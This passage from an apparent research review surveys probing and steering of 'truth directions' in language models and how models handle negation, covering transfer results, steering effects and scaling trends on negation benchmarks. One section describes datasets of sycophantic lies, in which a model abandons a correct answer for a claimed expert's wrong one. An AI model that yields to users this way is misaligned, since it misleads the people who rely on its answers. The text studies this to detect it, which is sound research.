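These failures have at least two possible causes. The model may compute whether a statement is true but represent the result along a different direction, or it may not compute it at all. The five-city result suggests the first, since the activations contain information that the two-city probe misses. However, a probe trained on five-city lists could also rely on features that happen to correlate with truth in that task. For three operations, the second explanation is more likely. When the prompt asked whether the equation was correct, even a probe trained on such equations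 had an AUROC of only 0.59. Comparing the probes with the models' own answers would help to distinguish the two explanations, but Poulis and colleagues didn't do this.

Transfer in the opposite direction, from arithmetic to city statements, gives some of the best evidence for a general truth signal. At layer 25, a probe trained only on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple, negated and conjoined city statements, although its training data contained no cities and no "not". Because AUROC cannot exceed 1, this average implies a score of at least about 0.87 on negated statements. Adding an instruction to judge correctness raised the average to 1.0. Probes trained on two operations had transferred weakly without the instruction but reached 0.96 with it.

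### A spectrum of truth directions

Ying and colleagues propose the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, which holds that the same model has some truth directions that work for every kind of truth, some that work for several kinds and some that work for only one. They tested it mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and used smaller Llama and Qwen2.5 models as checks.

Their data cover five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A language model wrote most of the statements, about 1,200 for each kind except ethics, which has 4,000 examples from an existing dataset. They also built two sets of lies. In the sycophantic set, the model answers a science or mathematics question, then sees the question again with a different answer from a user who claims expertise. If the model switches to the user's answer, the response counts as a lie. In the expectation-inverted set,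 the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement counts as a lie.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| definitions | empirical facts | 0.99 |
| sycophantic lies | definitions | 0.60 |
| any of the five kinds of truth | sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies | about 0.55 |
| expectation-inverted lies | the five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |

Probes generally transferred well between the five kinds of truth, which is good evidence for a direction that extends beyond recalled facts. But the data don't test whether the direction tracks truth regardless of whether a statement contains "not". Some of the false statements are true ones with "not" added, such as the claim that gravity is not the force that keeps planets in orbit. A probe that detected only "not" would therefore do slightly better than chance on several kinds of truth.

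The poor result on sycophantic lies has at least two possible explanations. The model may represent the user's error along another direction, or the user's claimed expertise may have changed the model's estimate of the right answer, in which case the response isn't really a lie. The model switched answers in only 8.5% of cases, and less often when it had been confident. Restricting the data to answers in which it had been confident gave similar results, which counts somewhat against the second explanation.

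Post-training seems to weaken the link between sycophantic lies and other falsehoods. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both the 70B and 8B Llama models. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B model.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, and Ying and colleagues take this as confirmation that a general direction exists. But such a direction can't represent literal truth on the expectation-inverted set, because it has to score true statements higher in ordinary prompts and lower when the prompt asks for dishonesty. It would be better described as tracking honesty as the datasets define it.

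A direction trained jointly on several subjects may also be a compromise between separate signals rather than a shared one. Suppose truth moves activations along one axis for geography and along a perpendicular axis for ethics. A direction halfway between the two would separate true from false in both subjects, even though the model has no common truth signal. Testing on new examples from the same subjects would not reveal this, but testing on a subject left out of training could. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions may be combinations of specific ones.

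When *t_A* and *t_N*, the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements, are perpendicular and equally long, the general direction *t_G* lies exactly halfway between them. It can then separate true from false statements of both polarities even if the two share no signal. Better evidence for a shared signal comes from statements outside the training data, such as number comparisons and German sentences, and from arithmetic probes that transfer to negated facts.

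Specific directions exist alongside the general ones. After Ying and colleagues removed the directions that several kinds of truth shared, new probes still did well on their own kind but were close to chance on most others. The topic-specific signals that Bürger and colleagues found after removing *t_G* and *t_P* are consistent with this. Ying and colleagues also removed everything that a linear probe could use for one kind of truth, then retrained probes on the others. These probes were still perfect on their own kind but transferred to some kinds and not to others, which suggests that most of the overlap is partial.

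Even a direction shared by many kinds of truth might track something other than truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?* that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge. They argue that when a model produces a falsehood from an association it learned in training, its internal processes resemble those of factual recall. For example, a model might name Sydney as Australia's capital because the two often appear together. If they are right, a truth probe could miss such an error whether or not the sentence contains "not".

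## Whether the directions affect answers, and how answers handle negation

A probe can read truth from a model's activations even if the model's answers don't depend on the signal the probe reads. Suppose later layers respond to an activation *a* only through the dot product *r · a*, where *r* is a fixed direction. If truth shifts activations along another direction *t*, a probe along *t* can separate true from false perfectly. But if *t* is perpendicular to *r*, moving *a* along *t* doesn't change *r · a*, so the answer stays the same.

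A model could plausibly use information about whether a statement is true. In the small networks that Ravfogel and colleagues trained, detecting a false statement improved the prediction of the next one. To test whether a model uses a particular direction, researchers shift its activations along that direction, which is called steering, and check whether its answers change.

### Turning false statements into true ones

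Marks and Tegmark chose where to steer using their experiment that copies activations between runs on true and false sentences. In LLaMA-2-13B, activations in three places affected the model's "TRUE" or "FALSE" verdict on a city statement: the city's name, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt, where the answer was already determined. They steered at the end of the statement.

They had the 13B and 70B models label affirmative statements about Spanish translations as true or false. They took directions from probes trained on other datasets and scaled each to a vector *θ*, so that adding *θ* to the average false statement in the probe's training set would raise its probe score to that of the average true one. They added *θ* to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. They recorded *D*, the model's probability of "TRUE" minus its probability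 of "FALSE".

The normalized indirect effect (NIE) expresses the change as a share of the gap between true and false statements. For false statements, it is

NIE = (*D′* − *D*⁻) / (*D*⁺ − *D*⁻).

*D*⁺ and *D*⁻ are the averages for true and false statements without steering, and *D′* is the average for false statements with steering. If *D*⁻ is −0.6, *D*⁺ is 0.8 and *D′* is 0.5, the NIE is 1.1/1.4, or about 0.79. An NIE of 0 means steering changed nothing, and an NIE of 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. When the steered statements are true, *D*⁺ and *D*⁻ swap places in the formula.

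The table gives the effects for mean-difference probes.

| Training data | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| cities and neg_cities | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| larger_than | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| larger_than and smaller_than | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| likely (no factual claims) | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

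Directions learned from statements about cities largely reverse the models' verdicts on Spanish vocabulary, so the verdicts respond to something the two topics share. But the shifts may have been larger than the scaling suggests. *Truth-value judgment in language models*, which reuses Marks and Tegmark's settings, lists layers 8 to 14 as the ones steered in LLaMA-2-13B. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so shifts in seven layers should add up to several times the natural gap between true and false. An NIE near 1 therefore doesn't show that a shift of natural size would reverse the verdict.

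In the 70B model, every direction derived from true and false statements was better at turning "TRUE" into "FALSE" than the reverse. Perhaps any disturbance makes this model less likely to answer "TRUE". The direction from the likely dataset is some evidence against this, because it had the opposite asymmetry, but random directions would be a better control. Steering with random directions can have a one-sided effect. When Nguyen and colleagues tried it on translations, it never added a negation but removed one in up to 8% of cases.

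The type of probe also made a large difference in LLaMA-2-13B, where the logistic regression direction from cities had effects of only 0.13 and 0.19, although the probes classified the translations about equally well. The scaling rule may explain part of this. For a mean-difference probe, *θ* is the whole gap between the average true and false activations. For any other linear probe, *θ* is only the part of that gap along the probe's direction, so a probe at 60 degrees to the gap produces a shift half as long. In the 70B model, the logistic regression direction from cities did about as well as the mean difference, with effects of 0.55 and 0.99.

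### What the negated sentences contribute

Adding neg_cities to the training data should help with steering the same way it helps with classification, by canceling out features that reverse under "not", such as association. The effects increased in all four comparisons, with the largest increase, from 0.58 to 0.81, in the 70B model.

By the two-direction equation, *θ* is 2(*t_G* + *t_P*) for a mean-difference probe trained on cities alone, and 2*t_G* for one trained with equal numbers of negated sentences. Adding negations therefore removes *t_P* and leaves *t_G* unchanged. Both vectors would work equally well if the verdict depended on *t_G* alone, and the vector from cities alone would work better if *t_P* also pushed the verdict toward "TRUE". The vector from cities alone worked worse, which suggests that the verdict relies little on the *t_P* of city statements. This evidence is indirect,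 since the two training sets also differ in features that the equation leaves out.

The number comparisons gave the opposite result in 13B. Adding smaller_than cut the effects from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53, even though it made the probes more accurate on the translations. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and do not explain it.

The length of *θ* may explain this. In 13B, the two number datasets separate in opposite directions, so averaging their gaps cancels much of both and leaves a short vector. Only the vector's direction matters for ranking statements, so a short vector can classify as well as a long one, but it shifts the activations less. In 70B, the directions agree, so little cancels, and adding smaller_than hardly changed the effects.

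The larger_than vector equals the combined vector plus the part that reverses between the two datasets. If the explanation is right, that reversing part must account for much of the larger_than vector's effect in 13B, even though the order of two numbers has no bearing on Spanish vocabulary. The reversing part may overlap with a broader signal, such as how probable the text is. Or a large enough shift along any of many directions may change the verdict. Repeating the test with both vectors rescaled to the same length would help distinguish these possibilities.

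None of these tests isolates *t_P*, because no vector consists of *t_P* alone and all the test statements are affirmative. A better experiment would steer along each direction separately, on both affirmative and negated statements. The table shows how the verdict should change if *t_G* and *t_P* are perpendicular.

| What the verdict depends on | Adding *t_G* | Adding *t_P* to affirmative statements | Adding *t_P* to negated statements |
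|---|---|---|---|
| *t_G* alone | toward "TRUE" | no change | no change |
| *t_P*, combined with "not" | no change | toward "TRUE" | toward "FALSE" |
| *t_P*, ignoring "not" | no change | toward "TRUE" | toward "TRUE" |

The result could differ between layers. If *t_P* represents association, adding it in early layers should have opposite effects on affirmative and negated statements, because the model has not yet combined the association with "not". Adding it in later layers might have no effect. Bürger and colleagues proposed intervening on the plane spanned by the two directions, but nobody appears to have steered along *t_G* and *t_P* separately.

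### Steering in other experiments

Mean-difference directions also steer models other than LLaMA-2. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, steering along them switched the true-or-false label in almost all cases, except in Qwen. Even in Qwen, it switched every label on one dataset.

*Truth-value judgment in language models* describes a different test that shifts the activations of a premise and then measures a probe's score for the statement that follows. Here too, the logistic regression direction had a smaller effect than the mean difference direction. Because the outcome is a probe score, the test shows that information about the premise reaches the later statement, but not that the model uses this information in an answer.

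Adding a direction shows only that a model responds to it, but researchers can test whether the model relies on it by removing it. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) includes both tests in its definition of a truth direction. The share of answers that flip should increase steadily with the size of the shift, and removing the direction should turn true answers into false ones. Removing a direction *r* of length 1 means replacing each activation *a* with *a* − (*r · a*)*r*, which sets its score along *r* to zero. The removal test is stricter than it needs to be. If zero lies midway between the true and false groups, removing *r* should make a model that relies on it uncertain, but need not make its answers false.

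Ying and colleagues provide the main evidence against a causal role for general truth directions. They found that steering along directions specific to one kind of truth raised a model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, but steering along the direction shared by all kinds slightly worsened its performance. They suggest that models may encode general truth directions without using them to produce truthful answers.

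This doesn't settle whether models use *t_G*. Ying and colleagues' directions are general across subjects and kinds of lying, but not across affirmative and negated statements. They also used logistic regression for their main experiments, and directions found with that method steered LLaMA-2-13B poorly even when mean-difference directions worked well. A mean-difference version of the general direction might have performed better.

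### Why larger models once did worse on negated questions

A model whose verdicts depend on a truth direction may still mishandle "not" when it answers questions. Several early studies found that larger models did so more often. *Beyond Positive Scaling* (Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) introduced NeQA, a set of 1,718 negated questions, each with two possible answers. For example, the options for "Child does not want?" are "love" and "marriage", and the second is the expected answer.

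The table shows their results for OpenAI's GPT-3. The hint was an instruction to choose the wrong answer to the original question whenever a question contained a negation. The worked examples applied this rule step by step.

| GPT-3 version | Parameters | Original questions | Negated questions | Negated, with hint | Negated, with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 350 million | 44% | 54% | 55% | 48% |
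| babbage | 1.3 billion | 47% | 54% | 47% | 48% |
| curie | 6.7 billion | 61% | 36% | 35% | 53% |
| davinci | 175 billion | 76% | 33% | 51% | 65% |

Without help, accuracy on negated questions fell as the models grew. With the hint, it fell and then partly recovered, and with worked examples it rose.

To explain this, Zhang and colleagues divide the task into two skills. Let *q* be a model's accuracy on the original questions, and *s* the probability that it treats a negated question differently from the original. There are two ways to get a negated question right. The model can know the original answer and reverse it, or it can have the original answer wrong and fail to reverse it. Its accuracy is therefore

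*A* = *q s* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*).

Rearranging this gives *A* = ½ + (2*q* − 1)(*s* − ½). If *q* is above ½, accuracy on negated questions is above 50% exactly when *s* is above ½. Increasing *q* further then raises accuracy if *s* is above ½ and lowers it if *s* is below ½. A model that ignores "not" has an accuracy of 1 − *q*, so its accuracy falls as its knowledge improves. Four made-up models of increasing size show how accuracy can fall and then rise when *q* improves steadily and *s* jumps late.

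| *q* | *s* | Accuracy on negated questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 40% |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 32% |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 26% |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 82% |

The formula closely fits the fall in GPT-3's accuracy. If the models ignored "not" completely, their accuracies on the original questions would imply 56%, 53%, 39% and 24% on the negated ones. The first three are within three points of the measured values, well within the error for a test of 100 questions. For davinci, an *s* of about 0.17 would give the measured 33%.

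The evidence that negation understanding jumps at large model sizes is weaker. Zhang and colleagues tested this understanding by asking models whether a sentence and its negation are the same or different. In the GPT-3 Text Series, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, accuracy stayed near 50% up to the first version of davinci and jumped to 95% in the second. But OpenAI trained the later versions of davinci differently and did not say that they were larger, so the rise can't be attributed to size.

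With the measured values for the second version of davinci, the formula predicts 85% accuracy on negated questions, but the model's actual accuracy was 56%. It evidently detected "not" when telling two sentences apart but didn't always apply it when answering questions.

The choice of questions made the fall steeper. Zhang and colleagues drew their 100 test questions from the parts of NeQA where accuracy on the original questions clearly improved with model size. In the parts they left out, GPT-3's accuracy rose little on the original questions and fell little on the negated ones, as the formula predicts.

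Zhang and colleagues also showed that training data can have the same effect as size. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models of several sizes on film reviews, each followed by a sentence about whether the review was positive. When 0.01% of these sentences contained a negation, larger models did worse on negated test sentences. At 0.1%, accuracy fell and then rose with size, and at 1% it rose throughout. More passes through the data shifted the trend in the same way. They suggest that training reduces errors on common sentences first and on rare ones, such as negated sentences, later.

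According to the summary in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Truong and colleagues (2023) also found that performance stayed flat or worsened as models got larger on six negation benchmarks besides NeQA. Only instruction training reduced the problem.

### Current models

NeQA is still in use. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) lists it as a benchmark, along with CondaQA, which has questions about passages containing negation, and NevIR, in which negating a search query should change the ranking of documents. But the most useful recent results on model size come from a newer benchmark.

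Yoon and colleagues added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions from six existing collections, which gave 105,048 examples. To answer "What is not the capital of Spain?", a model only has to avoid "Madrid". They measured how often a model changed its answer after negation, counting only questions it had first answered correctly. The table averages these rates over the four text collections, because not all the models can process the images in the other two.

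| Model | Answers changed under negation |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 39% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 45% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 46% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55% |

In the Gemma 3 series, the rate increases with size, the reverse of the old GPT-3 trend, but the largest model still repeats its answer more than 40% of the time. On one collection, however, the rate dropped from 66% to 50% between 4B and 12B before rising to 70%. Recent commercial models don't do better than Gemma 3 27B, so neither newer training nor greater general ability has removed the problem.

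Part of the increase could come from how the benchmark selects questions. Larger models answer more of the original questions correctly, so their test sets may include more facts that they barely know. Yoon and colleagues found that models more readily change answers they are less confident in. Comparing the Gemma models only on questions that all three answer correctly would remove this difference in test sets.

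The link with confidence resembles the account of Zhang and colleagues, in which a negated question can also be harder when a model has learned the fact well. Yoon and colleagues attribute this link to how models suppress the original answer, because suppression fails when that answer has strong support. A simpler contributing factor may be that people rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model may respond as if "not" were a mistake and answer the more common question.

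Small models can handle negation much better when the relevant information is in the prompt. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues gave models assumptions such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and asked whether a claim must be true, must be false or can't be determined. Qwen3-8B was nearly perfect when one assumption matched the claim, regardless of whether either contained "not". When the prompt also contained two irrelevant assumptions, its accuracy was 98.9%, compared with 89.4% for Phi-4 Mini Instruct. However, only three of the seven models exceeded 85% accuracy on every test. The other four scored below 60% when no assumption matched the claim, so their main difficulty there was recognizing that the answer couldn't be determined.

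### Do probes and answers improve at the same size?

The studies tested models of different sizes. The 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 ignored most negations in NeQA, while Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on affirmative city statements transferred to negated ones in the much newer Gemma-2-2b. Their probes also transferred in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but that model changed only 29% of its answers in Yoon and colleagues' test. Probing and question answering are very different tasks, though, because only the questions require the model to find an alternative answer.

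*Represented but misread* allows a fairer comparison because Laubrock tested both probes and true-or-false answers on the same negated statements. The table gives the sensitivity *d′* for six models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. A *d′* of 0 is chance performance, and 4.54 is the highest value the test allows.

| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
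| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The probes separated true from false negated statements perfectly in every base model, but the models' answers ranged from perfect to worse than chance. A model can therefore answer incorrectly even when a probe can recover the truth signal. The OLMo 2 and Apertus base models almost always answered "False", but that preference alone can't explain the low *d′* values, because *d′*, like AUROC, doesn't depend on the threshold.

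In this experiment, post-training corrected most of the failures and changed which signal a simple probe detects. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, probes trained on affirmative statements gave reversed results on negated ones. After supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example conversations, the same kind of probe reached *d′* values of +0.69 and +3.05. Both models' answers also improved at this stage.

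In the Llama models tested in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, by contrast, post-training hardly changed how many topics transferred. The difference may be due to where the probe was placed. Laubrock probed the end of a prompt that asked for a verdict, where the model is preparing its answer, while the Llama tests used statements without such a request. So the improvement may reflect how the model uses its truth signal when it answers, more than how it represents a statement on its own.

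Laubrock located where the change takes effect by swapping layers between the base and fine-tuned models. OLMo 2 still answered well when its first eight layers came from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one, but the improvement disappeared when the first 16 came from the base model. Laubrock also inserted the fine-tuned model's activations for the statement into the base model at layer 12, which produced 82% of the improvement. Evidently, the base model's later layers could use a better representation of the negated statement when they received one.

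In Apertus, the corresponding share never exceeded 23%, and most of the change occurred after the statement, in the part of the prompt that led up to the answer. Fine-tuning can therefore improve answers by changing the representation of the statement or by changing how the model uses it. Both models' training data contained more than 2,000 requests to judge statements true or false, which may have taught them this task.

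The two Gemma models are the only pair here that differ mainly in size. Answers improved from 4B to 12B both before and after post-training, while the probes were already perfect at 4B. This suggests that probes can recover a truth signal from models too small to use it reliably in their answers. But the base-model figures are uncertain, because those models gave the two answer words only 18% to 32% of their probability.

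Laubrock reports transfer from affirmative to negated statements only for OLMo 2 and Apertus, not for the two Gemma models. No study appears to have measured both this transfer and answers to the same negated statements across a series of model sizes.
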